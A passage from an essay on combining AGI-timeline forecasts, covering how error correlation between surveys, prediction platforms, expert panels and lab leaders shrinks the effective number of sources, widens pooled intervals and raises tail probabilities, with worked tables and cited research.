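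A correlation of 0.8 is close to the one between economists' errors in forecasting growth, where large common surprises dominate. It is more plausible for AGI forecasts if much of the disagreement between sources is about definitions, or if nearly everyone relies on the same few trends. Values above 0.8 are possible, but at 0.8 four sources are already equivalent to only 1.18 independent ones, so a higher value would change little.

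The range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ρ is not an 80% interval, because it does not come from a probability distribution. Using a single ρ also means treating every pair of sources as equally correlated, although two panels of forecasters probably have more in common with each other than either has with the head of an AI company.

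## The effective number for surveys, platforms, panels and lab leaders

Using a single ρ means assuming that two Metaculus forecasters' errors are as correlated as those of a Metaculus forecaster and a lab leader, which is hard to believe. The correlation between people within a source differs from the correlation between sources.

### People within groups

Suppose that one person's error has a variance of 1, made up of three uncorrelated parts. Everyone who forecasts AGI shares a part with a variance of 0.5, members of the same group share another part with a variance of 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is personal. Two people in the same group then have an error correlation of 0.8, and two people in different groups have one of 0.5. (These inputs are illustrative.)

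Now average the forecasts of g groups with m people each. The common part stays whole, the group part shrinks with the number of groups, and the personal part shrinks with the number of people:

variance = 0.5 + 0.3/g + 0.2/(g × m)

One divided by this variance is the number of effective people.

| Who is averaged | Variance | Effective people |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 0.802 | 1.25 |
| One group of 400 | 0.8005 | 1.25 |
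| Two people from different groups | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Four groups of 100 | 0.5755 | 1.74 |
| Ten groups of 100 | 0.530 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited groups | 0.5 | 2 |

Adding 300 people to a group of 100 leaves the effective number of independent sources at about 1.25, but drawing them from three new groups raises it to 1.74. Two people from different groups give a higher effective number than a single group of any size.

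The 1.74 is an effective number of people. The effective number of groups is 1.39, which is the variance of one group's average, 0.802, divided by the pooled variance, 0.5755. The two numbers are consistent, since each group is worth 1.25 people and 1.25 × 1.39 is 1.74. Dividing the variance of one survey's result by 1.74 would give 0.46 instead of the correct 0.58, because the survey has already averaged its respondents. From here on, the effective number is a number of sources.

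Weighting each person equally would also be a mistake. If the groups had 1,600, 1,900, 300 and 10 members, the two largest would get 92% of the weight, and the effective number of people would be 1.59. Weighting the four groups equally raises it to 1.74, even though ten people then have as much influence as 1,900.

### A correlation for each pair of sources

The next calculation uses four sources: the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus as the platform, LEAP as the panel, and the lab leaders. Each source's published forecast averages its members' forecasts, and the correlations are between the errors of these averages. They are judgments based on the evidence of shared information, methods and people.

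| Pair | Error correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and panel | 0.8 | Both rely heavily on practised forecasters who follow the same news and benchmarks. |
| Survey and platform | 0.5 | Both react to the same published results, but survey respondents answer once per round and platform forecasters can revise at any time. |
| Survey and panel | 0.5 | LEAP recruits some members from the population that AI Impacts surveys, but adds economists, policy experts and superforecasters. |
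| Survey and leaders | 0.5 | The same technical obstacle would surprise researchers and their employers, but only the leaders see unreleased systems. |
| Platform and leaders | 0.4 | Platform forecasters follow what the leaders say and release, but have no company to fund. |
| Panel and leaders | 0.3 | These two differ most in training, information and incentives, although a war or a breakthrough would surprise both. |

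The mean of the six correlations is 0.5. If the sources have equal error variances and equal weights, only this mean matters, according to a theorem by Diebold and colleagues. The effective number is then 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.60. An error of 0.1 in one correlation changes it by about 0.03. If all six correlations are 0.1 too low, the correct number is 1.43, and if they are all 0.1 too high, it is 1.82.

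The 0.8 correlation between the platform and the panel is the easiest entry to dispute. Metaculus's latest median is about 4 years away and the LEAP experts' is about 24, six times as far. In the earlier case with ρ = 0.5, the shared error and a source's own error were each typically a factor of 2.9. If the total error is the same size here, two sources would typically differ by a factor of 2.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and by a factor of 4.5 at 0.5. The sixfold gap therefore counts somewhat against 0.8. Different definitions of AGI may explain the gap, but pooling the published forecasts also pools their definitions. Lowering this entry to 0.5 would raise the effective number to 1.70.

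### How much better weights would help

Equal weights don't account for some sources being more redundant than others. The best weights minimise the variance of the pooled error. At that minimum, every source's error has the same covariance with the pooled error. If one source had a lower covariance, moving some weight to it would reduce the variance.

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives the general formula for the weights. It inverts the matrix of error variances and covariances, adds up each row of the inverse, and divides each row sum by their total so that the weights add up to one. When every source has an error variance of 1, that total is the effective number.

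For the matrix above, the best weights are 22% for the survey, 12% for the platform, 30% for the panel and 36% for the lab leaders. These weights raise the effective number from 1.60 to 1.64, so knowing the correlations perfectly would add about 2% to the precision.

The weights depend on differences in correlation that are too small to measure with the available evidence. The panel gets two and a half times the platform's weight only because its correlation with the leaders is 0.3 and the platform's is 0.4. If both were 0.35, each would get 21% of the weight, and the effective number would be 1.63.

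The lab leaders get the largest weight because their correlations with the other sources are low, but low correlation does not show that they are accurate. If their errors were 1.5 times as large as the other sources', with the same correlations, their best weight would be 6%. Giving them 36% would then produce a pooled variance of 0.87, compared with 0.78 under equal weights. Using the calculated weights instead of equal weights could therefore improve precision by 2%, but could plausibly reduce it by 10%.

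The next table repeats the calculation with a low and a high set of correlations. The order of the pairs is nearly the same in all three cases, but the differences between pairs shrink in the high case because no correlation can exceed 1.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and panel | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Survey and each other source | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Platform and leaders | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
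| Panel and leaders | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effective number, equal weights | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Effective number, best weights | 2.56 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Best weights (survey, platform, panel, leaders) | 24%, 19%, 25%, 32% | 22%, 12%, 30%, 36% | 20%, 0%, 40%, 40% |

The effective number ranges from 1.18 to 2.50 depending on the general level of correlation, while choosing the best weights adds at most 0.06. Work on estimating dependence should therefore start with the general level, before the differences between pairs.

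Reweighting helps more when the correlations are very uneven. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, gives an example with two units correlated at 0.9 and a third independent of both. The best weights cut the variance by 8.7% compared with equal weights, because equal weights give two thirds of the weight to two units that provide nearly the same information.

### Adding a near-copy

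Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question may be nearly a duplicate of Metaculus as a source. If it is added as a fifth source, its errors correlate with those of Metaculus at 0.95, and it has the same correlations as Metaculus with the other three sources, the mean correlation rises to 0.565. With equal weights, the effective number then falls from 1.60 to 1.53.

Adding a source made the pool less precise, although nothing is wrong with the new forecast itself. The platforms now have 40% of the total weight, and they were already the most redundant part of the pool. With the best weights, the effective number stays at 1.64. Letting Metaculus and Manifold share one source's weight is simpler because it requires no matrix, and it brings the number back to 1.60.

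Adding a near-copy of the lab leaders' forecast would instead raise the effective number slightly, to 1.63, because it would increase the leaders' share from 25% to 40%, which happens to be closer to their best weight of 36%. This gain depends entirely on assuming that leaders are as accurate as everyone else.

Removing one source at a time also shows how much each contributes. Without the leaders, the effective number of the remaining three is 1.36. Without the survey it is 1.50, and without the panel 1.55. Without the platform, Metaculus, it is 1.61, slightly more than with all four. Under the middle assumptions, then, Metaculus adds nothing that the panel and the leaders don't already provide, but this is no reason to discard it, because the result reverses in the low case.

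### Why a source can get a negative weight

In the high case, the platform's best weight was exactly zero. With slightly different correlations it would have been negative, so the pooled forecast would have moved away from the platform's forecast.

Two sources are enough to show why this can make sense. Let the better source's error have a standard deviation of 1 and the worse source's 1.5, with a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the better source's best weight is

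(2.25 − 1.2) / (1 + 2.25 − 2 × 1.2) = 1.05/0.85 = 1.24

and the worse source's is −0.24.

On average, the worse source's error is 1.2 times the better one's and in the same direction. Suppose the better source forecasts 10 years and the worse one 20. The worse source has probably overshot by more, so the gap suggests that both forecasts are too late. On the log scale, the best combination moves the better forecast away from the worse one by 0.24 of the gap, which gives 8.5 years. If the worse source had forecast 5 years, the combination would be 11.8 years. Both combinations lie outside the range of the two forecasts.

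Radchenko and colleagues show that the worse source's weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.67. At exactly 0.67 the worse source gets no weight, because it repeats the better one with added noise. *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations* (Soule, 2019) gives formulas for a larger pool in which every pair has the same correlation, one source is the most accurate, and the rest are equally accurate. The others' weights turn negative once their error variance exceeds 1/ρ² times the best source's, however many of them there are. That multiple is 4 at ρ = 0.5 but only 1.56 at ρ = 0.8.

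For AGI forecasts, both the correlation and the ranking of the sources are guesses. The table compares four ways of weighting the two sources when the guesses are right and when they are wrong.

| Weights on the supposedly better and worse source | Variance if the guesses are right (ρ = 0.8) | Variance if ρ is really 0.5 | Variance if ρ is 0.8 but the other source is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 and −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.79 |
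| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.77 and 0.23 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.41 |

The negative weight reduces the variance by 5% compared with using the better source alone. If the true correlation is 0.5, it increases the variance by 21%. If the two sources are ranked in the wrong order, the result is about twice as bad as a plain average. An ordinary weighted average would stay between the two forecasts.

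Ruling out negative weights prevents this kind of extrapolation. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that the rule is equivalent to shrinking the covariances, or assuming that the sources are less dependent than estimated. In this example, it has the same effect as lowering the covariance from 1.2 to 1.0 and the worse source's variance from 2.25 to 1.85, which makes the best weights exactly 1 and 0.

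Negative weights may help when forecasters have a long record. Radchenko and colleagues used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to test a method that chooses a lower limit on the weights from past performance. In many cases the best limit was not zero. The method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation forecasts, by up to 20% for growth and by more than 20% for unemployment. But it needs past forecast errors to choose the limit, and AGI forecasters have no record of these.

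### Soule's heuristic for few data

*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick, 2024) covers the case between these extremes, where experts have a short record. The record may give some indication of who is more accurate, but it is too short to estimate a separate correlation for every pair. Ten experts form 45 pairs, and a few of the estimates will probably be far off. The heuristic keeps the differences in skill and replaces all the pairwise correlations with one common value. It did better than the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with limited histories.

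Soule's earlier dissertation shows that weighting experts by separately estimated pairwise correlations can be less accurate than taking a plain average. In simulations with ten experts and eight past forecasts each, the plain average had an error 24% smaller than an average expert's, while the weighted forecast had an error 22% larger. Using the average of the estimated correlations for every pair made the error 34% smaller than an average expert's, and assuming a correlation of 0.3 made it 40% smaller.

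The errors of the simulated experts, and of the real economists in the dissertation, mostly had correlations well above 0.3. Using 0.3 still worked because a higher value exaggerates every apparent difference in skill, including those due to luck. The third row of the table above therefore uses ρ = 0.3, which avoids the worst results and keeps some of the benefit of knowing which source is better.

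Using the same 0.3 to calculate the effective number would make the pooled forecast seem more precise than it is. For four sources, it would give 2.1 instead of 1.60.

For AGI, the heuristic has even less data to use, because there are no past errors from which to judge skill. If we assume that all sources are equally skilled and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are best whatever that correlation is. The heuristic then reduces to the plain average, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, recommends as one option for short histories.

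### Which new source would help most

With equal weights, the effect of a fifth source depends on its average correlation with the existing four, r. If it is as accurate as they are, the new pool's variance is

(4² × 0.625 + 2 × 4 × r + 1)/25 = (11 + 8r)/25

where 0.625 is the variance of the existing pool. The new variance is lower than the old one only if r is below 0.58.

| Fifth source | Average correlation with the four | Precision, in units of one original source |
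|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.60 |
| Second platform, a near-copy of Metaculus | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Second survey of AI researchers | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| Source as correlated as the existing ones | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Source with little shared evidence | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| The same, with twice the error variance | 0.20 | 1.75 |

The second survey has a correlation of 0.8 with the AI Impacts survey and 0.5 with the other three sources. Adding it would not make the pool more precise, even if it covered thousands of researchers. A source with different evidence would add more than a typical source, even with twice the error variance.

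How much accuracy to give up for independence depends on the size of the group. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, divide forecasters into types. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more with one another than with those of other types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but the type whose members' errors covary least with one another should dominate a large one.

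To see why, suppose type A forecasters have an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with one another. Type B forecasters are half as precise, with a variance of 2, but have a covariance of 0.4 with one another. The covariance between the types is 0.3. The best group of three has two As and one B, because B's extra noise still matters in a group that small. The best group of 100 has 18 As and 82 Bs, because averaging removes most of the individual noise but not the covariance, which is lower among Bs.

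AGI forecasts involve both large and small groups. A survey or a platform is a large group, so its organisers should look for people who differ from one another, even if they are individually somewhat less accurate. The pool of four sources is a small group, so a source's own noise still matters, and a wildly inaccurate forecast isn't worth adding just because it is different. In the table above, the source with little shared evidence does better than a typical new source only if its error variance is less than about two and a half times the others'.

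Davis-Stober, Budescu, Broomell and Dana (2015) found that in large groups the trade-off between diversity and accuracy is linear. For a plain average, this is because the squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance among their forecasts. In the middle case, the mean squared error is 1 and the expected variance among the four forecasts is 0.375, so the average has an expected squared error of 0.625. A new member helps if it increases the variance by more than it increases the mean squared error. Because error is harder to observe than disagreement, choosing sources for their disagreement alone could easily fill a pool with bad forecasts.

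A better way to choose a new source is to ask what would make it wrong. Two groups of forecasters who both extrapolate from AI benchmarks would both be wrong whenever the benchmarks are misleading. Someone who estimated AGI's arrival from how long past technologies took to develop, or from measured changes in firms' productivity, would probably be less accurate but would make different mistakes. Few such forecasts exist in a form one could pool.

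Even these would share the errors that come from events nobody can foresee. If such events account for 0.3 of every source's error variance, and the sources' other errors don't offset one another, any new source will have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the rest. The best possible fifth source of ordinary accuracy would then raise the effective number from 1.60 to 1.87. A new pool with an unlimited number of sources that shared only these errors would have an effective number of 3.3.

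## How much interval width returns

To convert an effective number of 1.6 into years to plan for, we can start with four sources whose forecasts are identical, each with a median of 12 years and an 80% interval from 3 to 48 years. The forecasts are *log-normal*, meaning that each is a bell curve on the log-time scale.

### Four identical forecasts

Both ends of the interval are a factor of 4 from the median, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its median, so each source has a standard deviation of

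s = 1.386 / 1.28 = 1.08

Averaging the four multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/4, and therefore multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of that. On the log scale, the ends of the pooled interval move towards the median in the same proportion. In years, each end lies at a distance from the median of

factor = 4^√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/4)

At ρ = 0 the square root is 0.5 and the factor is 2, which gives an interval from 6 to 24 years. At ρ = 0.5 the square root is 0.79 and the factor is 2.99, which gives 4 to 36 years.

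| Error correlation ρ | Log width, compared with one source | Factor on each side | Pooled 80% interval, in years | Share of the lost width restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 6–24 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 2.40 | 5.0–29 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 2.99 | 4.0–36 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 3.59 | 3.3–43 | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 4.00 | 3–48 | 100% |

Pooling the sources as if they were independent halves the interval's width on the log scale, and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 restores more than half of the lost width. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 restores 26% of the loss, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 restores only 16%. A rough guess at ρ is therefore much better than assuming zero, even if the guess is off by 0.2.

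Most of the restored width, measured in years, is at the late end. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 moves the early end from 6 years to 4 and the late end from 24 to 36. But someone who has to finish a project before AGI arrives may care more about the early end, which is now a third sooner.

The gap between the independent and correlated intervals grows with the number of sources. Pooling ten identical forecasts would give an interval of 7.7 to 19 years if they were independent and 4.3 to 34 years at ρ = 0.5. The latter is close to the interval for four forecasts with the same correlation.

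A standard deviation of 1.08 is a reasonable approximation for the real sources, though their values vary a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert quartiles imply about 0.8, and Metaculus's latest quartiles imply about 1.45.

### Four forecasts that disagree

The next calculation keeps the same s but uses the medians from the earlier estimate of disagreement, which were 2, 6, 16 and 21 years. Counting from 2026, the 16 is the AI Impacts survey's 2042, which Portfolio reported, and the 21 is the LEAP superforecasters' 2047. The 6 represents an older Metaculus reading. The lab leaders' median of 2 and the width of their interval are assumptions.

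The average on the log scale is 8 years. The four methods below put very different intervals around it.

| Method | Variance on the log scale | 80% interval, in years | Late end divided by early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 0.29 | 4.0–16 | 4 |
| ρ = 0.5, stated widths | 0.73 | 2.7–24 | 9 |
| ρ = 0.5, own error estimated from the disagreement | 1.42 | 1.7–37 | 21 |
| Linear pool | 2.02 | 1.2–49 | 40 |

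One source's stated interval has a variance of 1.17 and a ratio of 16, so it falls between the second row and the third.

The interval that assumes independence, 4 to 16 years, excludes the lab leaders' median and the superforecasters' median, and the survey's 16 years is at its upper edge. These exclusions don't by themselves make the interval wrong, because if the errors were independent, the average would be much more reliable than any one source, and most of the sources could easily lie outside a correct interval. Someone who publishes this interval is claiming that the average of the four sources is that reliable.

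Only the correlation changes in the second row, so its interval would be just as wide if all four sources had given 8 years.

The third row uses the disagreement. The variance among the four medians is 1.14, which estimates the variance of each source's own error. At ρ = 0.5 the shared error has the same variance, and averaging removes three quarters of the own error and none of the shared error:

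1.14 + 1.14/4 = 1.42

The pooled variance is higher than a single source's stated variance of 1.17 because the disagreement between sources implies that their published intervals were too narrow, not because averaging added uncertainty. If own error and shared error each have a variance of 1.14, one source's total error has a variance of 2.28 and a standard deviation of 1.51, which is 1.4 times the stated one. For a source with a median of 6 years, the published interval would have been 1.5 to 24 years when it should have been 0.9 to 42. Pooling narrows that corrected interval by the usual 21% on the log scale, which still leaves it wider than the published one.

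The disagreement among the four medians is mild evidence of overconfidence. If the stated widths were right and ρ were 0.5, four sources would disagree at least this much about 12% of the time. Taken at face value, though, the stated widths favour ρ = 0 and the narrow pool, because the variance of 1.14 among the medians is almost exactly what independent sources with a variance of 1.17 would produce. Four medians are too few to settle whether the sources share error, and the reasons for expecting shared error don't come from these numbers.

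The third row also depends heavily on the assumption that the lab leaders' median is 2 years. If it were 4 years, the centre would move to 9.5 years and the variance among the medians would fall to 0.62. The interval would then run from 3.1 to 29 years instead of 1.7 to 37, almost matching the one based on stated widths. An adjustment of that size is easy to defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were a little too optimistic. In his judgment, a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The same adjustment turns 2 years into 2 to 6, although Todd was scoring predictions about particular capabilities, not AGI.

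The standard correction for a sample this small is to replace the bell curve with Student's *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails. This widens the interval from 1.7–37 to about 1.1–56.

The linear pool is the widest because it adds the sources' disagreement to their stated uncertainty and cancels neither. Its variance is 1.17 within the sources plus 0.85 (three quarters of 1.14) between them. This width is more reasonable than it looks, since repeating the third row's calculation with ρ = 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives practically the same interval, 1.3 to 49 years. Kahn noticed something similar when experts estimate the probability of an event. If they are nearly calibrated and highly correlated, his model's answer is usually close to a plain average of their probabilities.

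### Choosing ρ when the widths come from the disagreement

The choice of ρ matters far more when the disagreement sets the scale.

| ρ | 80% interval with stated widths | 80% interval with widths from the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0–16 | 4.0–16 |
| 0.2 | 3.3–19 | 3.0–21 |
| 0.5 | 2.7–24 | 1.7–37 |
| 0.8 | 2.2–29 | 0.5–134 |

With stated widths, each source's total error is fixed and ρ only divides it between the shared part and the source's own part, so the pooled interval can never be wider than one source's. In the last column, each source's own error is fixed, so a higher ρ adds shared error and widens the interval without limit. At ρ = 0.8 the interval runs from six months to 134 years, which few people who follow AI would accept as a description of what they know.

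Different definitions of AGI probably inflate the disagreement, but correcting for them changes the interval very little. If the definitions account for half the variance among the medians and the shared variance stays at 1.14, ρ rises to 0.67 and the interval is 1.9–34. With four or more sources, the width depends mainly on how wrong the consensus could be, and the disagreement has little direct effect.

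That suggests asking directly how wrong the consensus could be, without going through ρ. Someone who thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of three should end up with an interval of about 1.7–37, whatever correlation that implies.

### If the stated intervals are too narrow or too wide

Correcting for dependence could be of little use if the sources' own intervals are badly wrong. If forecasters are overconfident, dependence may be a small correction to a much larger error. If they are too cautious, the narrow interval that comes from treating them as independent may be about right by chance.

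The two problems are separate, and their effects multiply. Let k be the ratio of a source's true error to its stated error, so that k = 1 means an accurate interval and k = 1.4 means one that should be 1.4 times as wide on the log scale. Then

pooled log width = stated log width × k × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Kahn's model also has separate parameters for calibration and correlation. The next table shows the results of applying three values of k to the four identical forecasts.

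| | k = 0.7 (intervals too wide) | k = 1 | k = 1.4 (intervals too narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 7.4–19 | 6–24 | 4.5–32 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 5.6–26 | 4.0–36 | 2.6–56 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 4.9–29 | 3.3–43 | 2.0–72 |

Moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 makes the interval 1.58 times as wide on the log scale in every column, so uncertainty about k is no reason to ignore dependence. If ρ is 0.5, the independent pool's interval of 6–24 would be right only if k were 0.63, meaning that each source that published 3–48 was accurate enough to have published 5–29.

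That could happen if a source's published curve is itself a linear pool, and therefore too wide. The remedy in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) is to multiply the spread of each expert's distribution by a factor c before mixing. If the experts' widths are right, c should be below 1, but the ordinary linear pool, with c = 1, can be suitable when the experts are overconfident. In the example with unequal medians, a c of 0.70 would give the linear pool the same variance as the third row's 1.42.

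The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how large the effect can be. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those medians imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the log scale, compared with about 1.4 for the published curve, which averages everyone's probabilities. The spread between respondents explains most of the difference. The middle 70% of this group's answers for a 50% chance imply a standard deviation of 0.95, and adding that variance to the variance within a typical forecast gives a pool with a standard deviation of 1.3. The other half of the sample, who gave probabilities for fixed years and whose answers implied later dates, may account for the rest.

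With so many respondents, nearly all the personal error has averaged out, so the width should match the error that the respondents share. Given how much they disagree, the published standard deviation of 1.4 is right if their individual errors correlate at about 0.7. It should be 0.95 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.9 if it is 0.8. The economists' errors correlated at about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth, so the published curve could be too wide or too narrow.

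Evidence from checkable forecasts leans towards intervals being too narrow. Todd reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. He could compare five of his own formal forecasts with his intervals. Three outcomes fell inside, and two fell outside because AI had progressed much faster than he expected. If those were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer of five inside about a quarter of the time, so his record alone is weak evidence that his intervals were too narrow.

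Todd's most dramatic example comes from the AI Impacts survey. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. If the proof holds, the researchers expected to wait 29 years for something that took less than two. That is an error of a factor of about 17, compared with 2.9 for the typical shared error behind the third row. Todd chose the example because almost everyone missed it, so it is a poor guide to the average error, but it shows how large a shared error can be.

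Forecasters who build explicit models have been similarly surprised. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from their model, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. One surprise at the 4% level proves little, especially since METR says it wouldn't be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, the group was surprised even though it publishes unusually wide distributions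 and revises them every few months.

Nearly all of these misses were in the same direction, so a larger k is an awkward correction. It widens the interval at both ends, although nobody in these examples was surprised by how slow AI was. If AGI forecasts have the same fault as forecasts of benchmarks and proofs, the centre should also move earlier. How far depends on whether fast progress on tests and mathematics carries over to the rest of people's work, which the sources disagree about.

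### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reaches a wide interval without calculating any correlations. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, reports the same median. Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

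Ord gives two reasons for such a broad distribution. The first is that informed people disagree widely. Anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that peers outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly, even though those peers will be right about half the time in any given disagreement. The second is that many informed people have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, who is publicly known for short timelines. Ord thinks naming a single year hides this breadth, because most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five.

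Counted from early 2026, his early end is 3 years away and his median is 12, as in the four identical forecasts, but his late end is 100 years away instead of 48. On the log scale, his interval is 1.26 times as wide as one of those sources' intervals, so no value of ρ can produce it from their stated widths. At ρ = 0.5, producing it would require a k of 1.6. His interval is closer to the results for the four unequal medians. His late end is 33 times as far away as his early end, which is between the ratios of 21 for the dependence-aware pool and 40 for the linear pool.

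The resemblance to the linear pool arises because Ord treats the experts as holding rival views, any of which might be right. If they are instead making independent mistakes about the same quantity, their disagreement is a reason to average their views rather than spread probability over all of them. Ord's first reason for breadth would disappear if the experts agreed. Shared error would remain, so four sources that all say 12 years still leave an interval of 4 to 36 years at ρ = 0.5. Ord's second reason would also remain, since it depends only on how uncertain each expert is.

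Ord's late end has some support unrelated to dependence. The superforecasters' figure of 21 years assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but they give a 20% chance that it won't. Leaving out that chance shortens the late end of every pool that includes the figure. Without the assumption, the panel's 90th percentile is more than 74 years away, which is much closer to Ord's 100 years than to 37.

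## How much tail probability returns

For four identical forecasts, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 makes the 80% interval 1.58 times as wide on the log scale and a very early or very late arrival ten times as likely.

Each of the four sources gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 48. Both dates lie 1.28 standard deviations from the median of 12 years. Pooling shrinks the standard deviation but leaves the dates where they are, so in the pool's own standard deviations they are further out:

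distance = 1.28 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/4)

At ρ = 0, the square root is 0.5 and the distance is 2.56 standard deviations. A bell curve has 0.5% of its probability beyond that point. At ρ = 0.5, the square root is 0.79, the distance is 1.62 standard deviations, and the probability beyond that point is 5.3%.

| Error correlation ρ | Distance, in the pool's standard deviations | Probability in either tail | As odds |
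|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 0.5% | 1 in 190 |
| 0.2 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 1 in 47 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.3% | 1 in 19 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.2% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The gap between independent and correlated sources widens further into the tails, because a bell curve's tail thins faster and faster. Each source gives a 1% chance that AGI arrives within about a year, and another 1% that it takes more than 149 years. The pool gives each outcome a 1 in 600,000 chance at ρ = 0, and 1 in 600 at ρ = 0.5. Adding sources also widens the gap. With ten identical forecasts, the chance of arrival within 3 years is 1 in 40,000 if they are independent and 1 in 24 at ρ = 0.5.

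The four forecasts with medians of 2, 6, 16 and 21 years have a centre of 8 years, so their tails are unequal.

| Method | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival after 48 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| ρ = 0.5, stated widths | 13% | 1.8% |
| ρ = 0.5, own error estimated from the disagreement | 21% | 6.7% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 10% |

The late-tail probability differs by a factor of about 200 between the first and last rows. The linear pool's early-tail probability is somewhat suspect because nearly two thirds of it comes from the lab leaders, whose median is an assumption.

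### What a tenfold difference means for plans

Suppose a government could spend $1 million on a measure that would prevent $50 million of damage if AGI arrived within three years, and would be useless otherwise. At a probability of 0.5%, the measure would save about $260,000 on average, so it wouldn't be worth the money. At 5.3%, it would save about $2.6 million.

The late tail matters to people whose plans are useful only if AGI arrives late. A 20-year-old who will retire in 48 years and thinks AGI would make her savings irrelevant might skip a pension if the chance of needing it were 1 in 190. Skipping it would be much riskier if the chance were 1 in 19.

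Closer to the median, ρ matters less. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. Each of the identical forecasts alone gives almost the same probability, 21%. Pooling them gives 5% at ρ = 0 and 15% at ρ = 0.5, a threefold difference.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. In his interview with Wiblin, he says governments should also build institutions and treaties that may take many years. Both kinds of preparation look wasteful if the pool treats its sources as independent, because the combined probability of arrival in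 less than 3 years or more than 48 is then only 1%. At ρ = 0.5, that probability is 10.5%.

### The chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100

The log-time scale leaves out the chance that AGI never arrives, so it is easier to treat arrival by 2100 as a yes-or-no question. Suppose all four sources give a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists give the same chance that they will not have agreed by then that AGI exists.

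Kahn's model measures each forecast from a prior, and multiplies the evidence by the effective number of sources, m. In terms of odds,

pooled odds = prior odds × (source's odds / prior odds)^m

With an even prior, the prior odds are 1, so pooling raises the sources' odds to the power m. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Four independent sources give pooled odds of 0.25⁴ = 0.0039, a probability of 0.4%. At ρ = 0.5, m is 1.6 and the pooled odds are 0.109, a probability of 9.8%.

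| Prior chance of no arrival | m = 4 (ρ = 0) | m = 2.5 (ρ = 0.2) | m = 1.6 (ρ = 0.5) | m = 1.18 (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 9.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 74% | 46% | 29% | 22% |

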